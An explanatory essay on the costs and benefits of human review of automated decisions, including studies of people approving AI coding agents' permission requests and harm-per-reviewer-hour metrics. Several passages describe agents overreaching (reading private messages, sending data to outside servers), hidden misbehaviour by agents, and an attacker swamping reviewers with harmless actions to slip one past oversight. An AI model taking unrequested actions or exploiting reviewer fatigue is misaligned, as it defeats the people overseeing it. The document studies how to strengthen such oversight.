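If a flaw causes errors in a fraction *f* of cases, reviewers who check *m* randomly chosen cases and recognise every error have a 1 − (1 − *f*)^*m* chance of finding it. Checking the sample is worthwhile if this chance multiplied by the expected loss from the flaw exceeds the cost of *m* reviews.

Suppose a telephone company is about to send 200,000 bills from a new template. The template has a 2% chance of containing a flaw that would overcharge one customer in ten by $3. The expected loss on a single bill is 0.6 cents, far less than the $8 it costs to review one. The expected loss for the whole group is $1,200. Checking 30 bills costs $240 and has a 96% chance of revealing the flaw if there is one, so it prevents about $1,150 in expected losses if the company corrects the template before sending the rest.

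The timing matters because a sample can prevent only losses that haven't happened yet. Once customers have been overcharged, the company can still use the sample to find those it owes money. It has to refund the whole affected group, since refunding only the three or so customers in the sample would leave almost all of the overcharges in place.

A random sample can also miss a flaw that affects few people. If the flaw makes one case in 1,000 wrong, reviewers need about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing it. They can find it with fewer cases by sampling the people for whom the rule is most likely to fail. For Robodebt, that meant people whose earnings changed from fortnight to fortnight. If averaging produced a false debt for half of them, checking ten cases against payslips would have had a 99.9% chance of revealing at least one false debt.

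Successful appeals can also prompt a group review, though they leave out people who lack the time or confidence to appeal. An operator can set a rule that several similar reversals pause the whole group until someone examines their common cause. The operator should also add up losses by person, because someone who is wrongly charged $100 three times in a month has lost the same $300 as the bank customer, even if each charge belongs to a different group.

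## Whether reviewers catch errors in the costly cases

Sending a case to a person prevents harm only if the person notices that something is wrong. In the expected-loss rule, *r* is the share of errors that reviewers correct, and it is 90% or more in most of the examples so far. That assumption is most doubtful when cases are escalated by stakes, because the machine gets many of those cases right and reviewers rarely encounter an error.

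### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss targets more often when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes later experiments in which making targets rarer was enough to raise the miss rate from 10% to 30–40% or more.

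Experience doesn't seem to keep people from missing rare targets. Caruso and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists and airport security officers showed much the same pattern as novices. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Real scans and bags can also be hard to read, so rarity may not explain all of those misses.

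When targets are rare, people give up the search sooner and demand more evidence before they report one. Their attention may also drift. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a study of 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses of rare targets to such lapses. Most of the research is about searching images, but Caruso and colleagues mention a similar effect when people compare faces, which is closer to comparing an invoice with a record.

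Demanding more evidence makes sense if the goal is to be right as often as possible. Suppose that half of a company's payments are wrong, and a checker misses 7% of the wrong ones and stops 7% of the correct ones. If the share of wrong payments falls to 1%, the checker will make the fewest mistakes by missing about half of them and stopping only about 0.1% of the correct ones. (This assumes that the checker's suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for correct and wrong payments.) But if missing a wrong payment costs 99 times as much as stopping a correct one, the checker should keep the original 7% rates to minimize expected loss, because the higher stakes exactly offset the rarity.

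People make only part of this correction. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets more quickly and accurately when rewards were unequal than when all targets earned the same. When reward and rarity had opposing effects, the effect of rarity was stronger. Telling reviewers that large payments matter more should help, but it probably won't make them as alert as they would be if errors were common.

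### Why reviewers defer to the machine

A reviewer who sees the machine's answer first has another reason to approve it. Suppose 0.2% of payments are wrong, and the invoice has an odd layout in 60% of wrong payments and 5% of correct ones. An odd layout then raises the chance of error to only about 2.3%. Over several months, a reviewer who objects to such invoices will learn that the machine was nearly always right, and may stop objecting. Yet the expected loss on a €40,000 payment with that layout is about €940, which easily justifies a phone call to the supplier.

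The machine's answer can also limit what the reviewer checks. If the screen shows that an account number matches the company's records, the reviewer may not ask whether someone has altered the records. A misleading figure similarly reassured the Citigroup trader. Reviewers then miss the machine's errors that they are there to catch.

### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have tested what happens when a checker already knows the answer, though from a colleague instead of a machine. Many hospitals require a second nurse to check high-risk medicines. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the drug and dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse shares some of that answer, for instance by reading out the dose.

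In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent check for 3,563 of these doses, but only 36 (1%) received one. Another 92.5% of the 3,563 received a primed check. The table combines both kinds of check, and its error counts include departures from hospital procedure as well as wrong drugs and doses.

| Hospital policy | Doses that a second nurse checked | Errors per 100 checked doses | Errors per 100 other doses |
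|---|---|---|---|
| Check required | 93.5% | 72 | 71 |
| Check optional | 26.4% | 29 | 37 |

The required checks did not detectably change the number of errors or their potential severity. Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, or about 133 hours a day across the hospital. When the check was optional, doses that a second nurse checked had fewer errors. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for a check, so the benefit may come from checking when a person is unsure. But nurses who ask for a check may also be more careful in other ways.

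The Sydney nurses made too few independent checks to show whether such checks work. A trial reported in March 2026 tested them with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals, who gave medicines in a simulation with planted errors. Nurses checking alone found 66.3% of the errors, and pairs checking independently found 77.7%. If each nurse in a pair had searched as well as a nurse working alone, and their misses had been unrelated, the pairs would have found about 89%.

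Experienced nurses found 63.2% of errors alone and 82.5% in pairs. Nurses with less than five years' experience found 73.0% alone and 67.0% in pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. The newer nurses also found fewer errors as the first of two checkers than alone, which suggests that they relied on the second nurse. An independent check added about five minutes to each set of medicines. The trial didn't include primed checks, so it doesn't separate the effect of independence from the effect of having a second person.

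In an earlier simulation, reported in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), 7 of 21 pairs who double-checked noticed a planted error, compared with 2 of 22 pairs who didn't double-check. Most pairs in both groups missed it. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a review of 13 studies, found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking is better than a single check.

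Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, list reasons nurses skip the check or do it badly, including interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse. They recommend requiring independent checks only in higher-risk situations and providing the staff to do them.

### What people approve when an AI agent asks

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are safe, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on a coding task and approved or refused the agent's requests. In each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary command with a clearly dangerous one.

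Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. The share who refused was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of this drop may be because testers who quickly clicked through requests reached 50 sooner. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

The testers would also have added little to the automated check. It let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of those, or 5%. Combining both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

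The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and they weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own files. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was announcing that the automated check would replace most permission requests. Its data from real use showed a similar pattern, though. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the test because users may choose different settings for different work.

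scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players approved or refused a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Across more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, players missed 12% of obviously destructive commands but 35% of those that went beyond the task, such as opening a file of access keys.

Players most often missed a command that looked like a routine request to run an analysis but sent data to an outside server. The game displayed the full script just above the request, and 65% of players still approved it. Players also refused many safe commands. Only 21% caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe ones.

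In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who didn't work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve or reject every action. For another, a model allowed eight of the actions and asked about the other ten. A third group set its own rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

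| Test | Requests per person | Share that were dangerous or unrequested | Share of those that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | More than 50 in some sessions | One request per session | 86% |
| Players of the game | About 10 | 34% | 34% |
| Yan, asked about every action | 18 | 39% | 40% |
| Yan, asked after a model's screening | 10 | 70% | 46% |
| Yan, asked under the user's own rules | 11 | 52% | 67% |

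People approved a far larger share of the dangerous requests in Anthropic's test, where such requests were rare, than in the game, where they were common. That fits the low-prevalence effect, but the game also warned its players about threats, which could also explain the difference. Yan's results give no sign that fewer requests made people more careful, although 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, since a user might be glad the agent had called the airport to confirm a flight.

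Many users give up on approving requests one by one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and judged that the user's review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent had permission to act without asking, and in 31, the request didn't show clearly what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that people may approve requests out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep working, so a long record of approvals isn't good evidence that they trust the agent.

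None of these tests varied how confident the agent appeared. They show that people approve many harmful requests, but not how much of this is due to deference to the agent rather than fatigue, haste or the rarity of the danger.

### Other ways to protect against grave errors

Reviewing large payments can be worth the cost even when reviewers miss most errors, as the earlier arithmetic showed. But a catch rate of 13.6% leaves 86% of the expected loss, so an operator who wants to prevent a serious error needs more than routine approval.

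Hard blocks don't depend on anyone's attention. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a design in which fixed rules first refuse dangerous actions and then allow low-risk ones, and a person decides only what remains. Anthropic designed its automated check never to approve sending a company's code or passwords to an outside destination. Users who need to do this must run the command themselves or leave the mode that uses the check. A hard block costs most when legitimate actions resemble harmful ones. If two in every 1,000 blocked actions are harmful, and completing each of the others by hand costs €15, the block costs about €7,500 for each harmful action it stops.

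**A delay** helps only if someone notices the error before it ends. Suppose it costs €5 to hold a €40,000 payment for a day. With a 0.2% chance of error, the payment has an expected loss of €80, so the delay is worthwhile if more than about 6% of errors are noticed that day. Delaying a payment costs much more if it is someone's wages.

**Staged execution** starts with a small part of the action. A company can email 500 of its 50,000 customers and wait for complaints before sending the rest. It can also send a supplier €1 and phone to confirm that it arrived before sending the full amount. The first 500 customers still receive any mistake, and everyone else has to wait. Staging works only if the company can divide the action and the first step would reveal the error.

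Undoing an action requires preparation beforehand. If an agent moves files to a folder that is emptied after 30 days, someone has a month to notice that an important one is missing. The company has to pay for the storage, and it may keep personal data for longer than it promised. Undoing an action also helps little if an outsider has already read a secret.

**Not automating** means a person makes the decision from scratch, with no machine's answer to defer to. If each large payment takes 15 minutes, 100 a day take 25 hours of work, which requires more than three full-time employees. Those employees will also make mistakes, so this is safer only if they are more reliable than the machine with whatever safeguards it has.

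### Whether better-designed review can restore detection

Defenders of human review can reply that these studies mostly tested poor versions of it. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. They seem to engage more with plans, although they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they have spotted a danger. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask users to approve a plan instead of each step. This reduces interruptions, but users may not see a harmful step that the plan left out.

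Sending reviewers fewer requests is unlikely to be enough, because Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Reviewers also need to see what an action would do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen that links each request to the agent's earlier actions and shows their combined consequences. This could help reviewers catch a command that looks harmless until they know what the agent has already changed.

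The evidence is better for inserting test cases with known errors. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among similar shapes. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary images. The students found it more often when the researchers added 50 test images, either scattered among the others or in one block, and told the students after each whether it had contained a T. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

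In a second experiment, people looked for two letters, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the test images. Tests based on last year's frauds may therefore do little to help reviewers notice a new kind of fraud.

Airports in many countries already use test cases, in which software adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and tells the screener after they respond. A company could do the same with payments. If 0.2% of its 100 large payments a day are wrong, a real error appears about once every five days. Adding ten false invoices a day would raise the share of wrong payments in the queue to about 9%. Reviewers would spend about a tenth more time, and the company would have to make sure that none of the false invoices could be paid.

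Some simpler remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed. Becker and colleagues report that it persisted when people were made to wait before answering, were filmed, or were shown which parts of an image they hadn't looked at. Feedback can even make the effect worse, according to research that Caruso and colleagues discuss. Reviewers who are told after every case that they were right to approve it learn how rare errors are and become less suspicious. Feedback that emphasises misses can have the opposite effect.

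Reviewers can also make an independent judgement before they see the machine's answer. For example, a reviewer could find the supplier's account number in the original contract and type it in, and the software would compare it with the number on the payment. This costs more because the reviewer repeats part of the work. Suppose an independent check costs €20 and catches 78% of errors, the share that pairs of nurses caught in the 2026 simulation. Checking the company's 100 large payments, which have a combined expected loss of €8,000, would cost €2,000 and prevent €6,240 of that loss.

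Routine approvals that catch 13.6% of errors would cost €200, at €2 each, and prevent about €1,090 in losses. After costs, the independent checks would save about €4,240, compared with €890 for routine approvals. Payment checks may not work as well as the nurses' checks did, but they would still save more than routine approvals if they caught over 36% of errors.

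## Measuring a policy by harm averted per reviewer hour

An operator choosing between quick approvals and slower independent checks needs a measure, such as harm averted per reviewer hour, that counts both the harm they prevent and the time they take. This measure is harder to calculate than accuracy because it depends partly on what would have happened without the review.

### How accuracy and error counts reward the wrong policy

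Some operators judge an escalation policy by the share of the system's errors that it sends to people. By this standard, the company with four payments and time for two reviews should check A and D, although checking B and D would avert more than five times as much loss.

Yu and colleagues call this measure cost-blind, and their river-temperature test shows why. One policy sent 93.2% of the model's errors to review, the highest share in the test. It reviewed 74.8% of days, and its total penalty was 1.244 units a day, three times that of Chow's rule. The published figures imply that it left about six errors unreviewed, all of them dangerous days the model had called safe. The unadjusted model's penalty was about 2.6 units a day, so each review averted an average of about 2.8 units under this policy and about 8 under Chow's rule.

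Accuracy has a similar flaw. Sayin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking and recomputing the value of machine learning models*, propose scoring a system that hands its doubtful cases to people by

(1 − *ρ*) × (*α* − *k* × (1 − *α*)).

Here *ρ* is the share of cases handed to a person, *α* is the model's accuracy on the rest, and *k* is the harm of an error divided by the benefit of a correct decision. A score of zero means the system is no more useful than giving every case to a person. Suppose *k* is 10. A model that decides every case with 90% accuracy scores −0.10, so it does more harm than good. Another model is 88% accurate overall, but it is confident on 70% of cases and gets 99% of those right. If it hands over the rest, it scores 0.62. Sayin and colleagues point out that ranking models by accuracy amounts to setting *k* to zero.

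### What the measure includes

Let *N* be the harm that the automated decisions would do with no review, *W* the harm that remains with the policy in place, and *T* the hours that reviewers spend. Harm averted per reviewer hour is

(*N* − *W*) / *T*.

*W* includes harm from errors that reviewers miss or never reach, from correct decisions they overturn, and from delays while cases wait. *T* includes time spent on random checks, second opinions and reviews of decisions that turn out to be correct.

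Suppose a company would lose $100,000 a month without review. With review, it still loses $40,000 to uncorrected errors, pays $6,000 in penalties for late payments, and loses $4,000 because reviewers stop some genuine payments. If the reviews take 200 hours, the policy averts $50,000 / 200 = $250 of harm per reviewer hour. Leaving out the delays and the reviewers' mistakes would raise the figure to $300.

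Facebook has used a similar idea. Makhijani and colleagues define the "review value" of a post as the rate of bad experiences that a review prevents, relative to the review's cost and effort. The aim is to maximize review value with a fixed amount of reviewer time.

### Taking cases in order of rate

The earlier comparisons of the four payments assumed that every review took equally long. Suppose instead that the times differ as follows.

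| Payment | Harm averted by a review, on average | Review time | Harm averted per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $16.20 | 2 minutes | $486 |
| B | $450.00 | 60 minutes | $450 |
| C | $2.25 | 60 minutes | $2.25 |
| D | $81.00 | 6 minutes | $810 |

Ranked by harm averted per reviewer hour, D comes first, followed by A, B and C. If an hour of review costs the company $50, it should not review C.

This order can fail when time is short. With exactly one hour, a reviewer who starts with D and A averts $97.20 in eight minutes but cannot finish B in the remaining 52. Reviewing B alone would avert $450. This is not a problem if the reviewer can finish B in the next hour, because D, A and B together take 68 minutes and avert $547.20.

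Ordering by rate works well when there are many small cases, because little time is left over. It falls short of the best possible choice by at most the harm averted by the first case that doesn't fit. If that case would avert $20 and the day's reviews avert $5,000, the shortfall is at most 0.4%. For a queue with a few large cases, the operator can compare the list with the first case that didn't fit and choose whichever averts more. If each case would fit by itself, this averts at least half as much harm as the best choice, and in the example it selects B.

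### Cases that get worse while they wait

The hourly rates above don't change while a payment waits for review, but a harmful post gains viewers and a sick patient may deteriorate. For these cases, the order of review should depend on how much harm each hour of delay adds. A high-stakes case can safely wait if the operator has already stopped the decision from taking effect and the delay does little harm.

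The standard queueing rule, the *cμ* rule, ranks cases by the cost of an hour's delay (*c*) times the number of such cases a reviewer can finish in an hour (*μ*). Suppose one case loses $100 an hour until its review is finished and takes 30 minutes to review, while another loses $60 an hour and takes 10 minutes. Their scores are 100 × 2 = 200 and 60 × 6 = 360, so the second goes first. The two cases lose a total of about $77 in this order and $90 in the other.

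Van Mieghem (1994), in *Dynamic Scheduling with Convex Delay Costs*, credits the rule to Smith for jobs that are all present at the start, and to Cox and Smith for jobs that keep arriving. The rule is optimal when each hour of delay costs the same. Van Mieghem extends it to jobs whose hourly delay cost rises as they wait, such as a payment that incurs a penalty after noon. The extended rule uses the cost of further delay at a job's current age and takes the oldest job of the highest-scoring type. This is close to optimal when reviewers are working near full capacity.

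Makhijani and colleagues explain why Facebook's queues don't meet the usual conditions. More posts arrive than reviewers can handle, the volume changes over time, and severity is unknown before review. The growth in a post's views may also slow down rather than speed up.

Another rule ranks cases by the total harm they are expected to do from now on. It suits queues in which cases leave on their own, as a post does when people stop viewing it. Gocmen and colleagues give an example in which both rules fail. In each period, one text post and one video arrive, and reviewers have time for one post. An unreviewed text post does 2 units of harm in each of five periods. A video does 3 units in the first period, and is then equally likely to do no more harm or to do 6 units in each of the next four.

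A new video does more harm than a text post at the moment (3 against 2) and is expected to do more in total (15 against 10). Both rules therefore always choose the video, and every text post does its full 10 units of harm. Reviewers can do better by waiting one period, then reviewing the video if it has taken off and a new text post if it hasn't. This reduces the average harm per period from 10 units to 8, with 3 from the video and 5 from text posts.

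Meta has used a score that works somewhat like the *cμ* rule. According to *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), Meta calculates a post's "integrity value" by adding a constant to the predicted future views and multiplying the sum by severity. It then selects the post whose value it estimates is changing fastest.

Keeping reviewers busy can also increase delays. In one of Facebook's simulations, moving a queue to another site raised the share of reviewers' time spent on cases from 96.4% to 99.6%, but it also raised the average time to a decision from 189 seconds to 1,343. Reviewer hours didn't change, so a measure that left out delay would not have shown the difference.

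### Estimating what would have happened

An operator can count reviewer hours but can't observe the same case both with and without review. If a reviewer blocks a suspicious payment, the company may never learn whether it was fraudulent, and an error may stay hidden if nobody reviews the payment. Gocmen and colleagues describe a similar gap in moderation data, where nobody can see how many views a harmful post would have had if the platform hadn't removed it.

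The operator can use the random checks described earlier to estimate the harm in unreviewed cases, by dividing the loss from each error found by that case's chance of being selected.

Suppose 50,000 small payments and 1,000 large ones went through without review. The company audits 1% of the small payments and 20% of the large ones. It finds three errors of $40 each among the small payments and two of $10,000 each among the large ones. Each small-payment error counts 100 times and each large-payment error five times, so the estimated loss is $12,000 + $100,000 = $112,000. Scaling up all the audited payments by the same factor would give about $1.5 million, because the company audited large payments at 20 times the rate of small ones.

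The operator can also measure what the reviews achieve by letting a random share of the escalated cases go through unreviewed. Suppose the policy escalates 1,000 payments a month and 100 of them skip review. The unreviewed payments lose an average of $90 each, while the reviewed ones lose an average of $20, including the costs of delays and reviewers' mistakes. Each review therefore averts an average of $70 in losses, or $420 per reviewer hour if a review takes ten minutes.

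Skipping reviews is acceptable for small refunds, which the company can correct later, but not for a patient who may be dying or a post that shows child abuse. A lottery among cases near the cutoff is easier to justify. If 300 cases have similar scores and there is time for 100, choosing the 100 at random doesn't deny anyone a review that reviewers had time for. It also measures the harm averted by reviewing borderline cases, which a manager needs to know before hiring another reviewer.

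A randomized test can still mislead if the two groups affect each other. Makhijani and colleagues note that Facebook's reviewers each work on several queues, so a change to one queue alters how much time they have for the others. Assigning whole teams at random, as the CONCERN trial did with hospital units, reduces this problem but requires more cases for the same precision.

### When one loss decides the result

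Rare large losses make these estimates unstable. Suppose a company leaves 1,000 payments like B unreviewed, each worth $250,000 with a 0.2% chance of error. The true expected loss is $500 per payment. But the estimate has about a 14% chance of being zero, if none of the payments are wrong, and about a 14% chance of being at least $1,000, if four or more are. The test would also cost an average of $450,000 in losses that reviewers would have prevented.

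The company would need about 384 errors, from roughly 192,000 payments, to estimate the loss within 10% with 95% confidence. It can avoid the cost of skipping reviews by checking every large payment, counting the errors found and using planted errors to estimate how many the reviewers missed. It would still find only about two errors per 1,000 payments, so the estimate would remain imprecise.

Weighting makes the swings larger. If the company audits 1% of its large payments and finds one error of $250,000, that error adds $25 million to the estimate. Auditing large payments more often reduces the weight of each error.

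Gocmen and colleagues had a similar problem with their YouTube data. Their uncapped forecasts of future views had a root-mean-square error of about 4.0 million views on one half of the videos and 1.9 million on the other. The difference came from a single extremely viral video. With their cap on views, the errors were about 371,000 and 416,000. A cap makes policies easier to compare but leaves out part of the largest losses, which are the main reason to escalate by stakes. An operator can report the result both with and without the cap.

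### Related measures in medicine, banking and social media

Medicine has the most developed alternative, called net benefit. According to *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds*, a study of mammography, Peirce published the formula in 1884. It is

TP / *n* − (FP / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*),

where *n* is the number of patients, TP is the number of true positives (sick patients whom the model flags), FP is the number of false positives (flagged patients who don't have the disease) and *t* is the lowest probability of disease at which treatment is worthwhile. A threshold of 10% means that doctors will accept up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one.

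*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies net benefit to 894 women with ovarian tumours, 434 of which were malignant. At a threshold of 10%, a model called ADNEX flagged 414 of the malignant tumours and 164 benign ones. Its net benefit was 414/894 − (164/894) × (1/9) = 0.44. Giving all the women advanced surgery would have scored 0.43. The difference is equivalent to finding about 13 more cancers among these women without any additional unnecessary surgery.

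In the same study, correcting the model's probabilities noticeably reduced accuracy, but the measures that weight errors by their harm improved or stayed the same. A missed cancer and an unnecessary operation count equally towards accuracy, so accuracy fell when the corrected model flagged more benign tumours.

Net benefit assumes that the hospital can treat everyone the model flags. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, calculate how much net benefit remains when resources are limited, for example to three intensive care beds. Converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk recovers some of the benefit, but makes each false positive more harmful. *Beyond predictive metrics* comes closer to measuring harm averted per reviewer hour. It simulates a clinician with limited time, estimates how many return visits to the emergency department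 the clinician prevents, and subtracts the clinician's wages from the savings.

| Measure | Where people use it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit | Medicine | Differences in harm between patients with the same disease, and review time unless the threshold reflects it |
| Alerts reviewed per true case | Hospital wards | Whether the review helped the patient |
| Value of fraud prevented | Banking | Delays to genuine customers and analysts' hours |
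| Views of violating posts | Social media | Severity, wrongly removed posts and reviewers' hours |

Alerts per true case is the easiest measure to calculate. In Birmingham it was about 52 for a NEWS2 trigger of 5. But a trigger that mostly finds patients whom nobody can help may have the same ratio as one that saves lives. A bank that counts every blocked transfer as prevented fraud also counts genuine transfers that customers gave up on.

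Meta, YouTube and Snapchat all report the share of views that go to content that breaks their rules, according to Gocmen and colleagues. This share is a better measure than the number of posts removed, because a post that nobody sees does little harm. But a platform can improve the figure by deleting every doubtful post, so it also needs to count wrongful removals.

### What evaluations from 2025 and 2026 measured

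Recent evaluations measure parts of harm averted per reviewer hour, but mostly in simulations or on past data. Gocmen and colleagues counted the reviews their method saved, so they didn't have to assign a value to a view. Their count can be converted to reviewer hours saved if all reviews take equally long.

*READY or Not* (2026) similarly looks for the least human review an AI agent needs to meet a required level of reliability. In one comparison across 496 policies, a rule based only on confidence sent an average of 53.0% of cases to a person. A rule that also escalated every "indeterminate" verdict sent 48.9%. These figures measure the burden on reviewers, not the harm that review prevents.

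There is less evidence from software development. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2025 experiment on hidden misbehaviour by AI agents, in which targeted escalation detected about 15% more of it than blanket oversight at the same rate of false alarms. But the paper did not measure maintainers' time or the defects that escaped review, and it describes the benefit for reviewers' attention as a design claim. Medicine has a similar gap. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models for heart surgery, found that few machine-learning studies had calculated net benefit.

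The simulation by Zhang and colleagues lets readers compare harm averted with the number of human approvals. The table uses 100 tasks and measures harm averted relative to having no checks. Automated checks, which used the same amount of computing under every rule, averted some of that harm.

| Rule | Harm averted | Approvals | Harm averted per approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 24.4 | 138 | 0.177 |
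| Stakes | 29.2 | 276 | 0.106 |
| Doubt × stakes | 30.8 | 252 | 0.122 |
| CASEL's cost rule | 30.5 | 174 | 0.175 |

Doubt averts the most harm per reviewer hour but the least harm in total. Moving from doubt to the cost rule adds 36 approvals, which avert about 0.17 units each, almost as much as the average approval under doubt. Moving from the cost rule to the product adds another 78 approvals, which avert about 0.004 units each. An operator should therefore compare policies at the same number of reviewer hours, or estimate how much harm each additional hour would avert.

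### How people can game the measure

A manager judged by the ratio can improve it by reviewing less. In the payments example, reviewing only D averts $810 an hour. Adding A and B reduces the average to about $483 but increases the total harm averted from $81 to $547.20. Setting the number of hours in advance removes this incentive.

The manager can also exaggerate the harm that would have occurred without review. They could, for example, compare the reviewers with an outdated model that makes many errors, or count the full amount of a mistaken payment that the company would probably have recovered. An auditor can prevent this by setting the baseline and the dollar value of each kind of error before anyone sees the results.

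Hours can be manipulated too. Makhijani and colleagues note that reviewers' productive hours often differ from their working hours, and that mouse and keyboard activity gives only a rough estimate. A reviewer who reads a long contract without touching the mouse may appear idle. An operator can also shift work to people whose time it doesn't count, as when a bank makes customers spend an hour proving a transfer is genuine.

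Outsiders can exploit the limit on reviewers' time. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models an attacker who hides a malicious action among many harmless ones that also need approval. Reviewers in the model become less reliable as their workload grows, so escalating everything can help the attacker. The model starts with a perfect reviewer and uses only 125 actions, so its figures are less useful than the general pattern.

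### Prices and harms without prices

In one part of the same study, escalating everything had the lowest total penalty. That result depended on the ratio the researchers chose, which treated a missed dangerous action as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. They acknowledge that a lower ratio would favour less escalation.

*Safety-Flag* (2026), a comparison of AI content moderators, shows how the weights given to errors can change the ranking of models. It adds up false alarms and misses, weighted by how common harmful content is and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Qwen2.5-32B had the lowest weighted total in most conditions. OLMo-2-7B did better when harmful content was rare, and Gemma-2-9B did better only when harmful content was common and misses were weighted heavily. An operator can test a policy by repeating this calculation with several plausible weights.

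A policy can score very well on harm averted per reviewer hour while increasing harms that are never assigned a monetary value. These include a customer's embarrassment at a false accusation, the loss of privacy when a stranger reads a message, and the distress of moderators who watch violent videos all day.

Refusing to estimate harm also has a drawback. In *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), people who had worked in the industry said that the costs of moderation are immediate and visible, while its benefits build up slowly and are hard to see. They described chronic underinvestment, and one said that performance reviews reward new features instead. Even a rough estimate of harm averted could help such teams argue for more reviewers.

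Operators can report harms they haven't put a dollar value on next to the ratio, each in its own units. Suppose one policy averts $400 of harm per reviewer hour and leads a bank to report 12 innocent customers to the police each year, while another averts $380 and leads to two such reports. The bank's managers have to decide whether an extra $20 per reviewer hour justifies ten more false reports a year.
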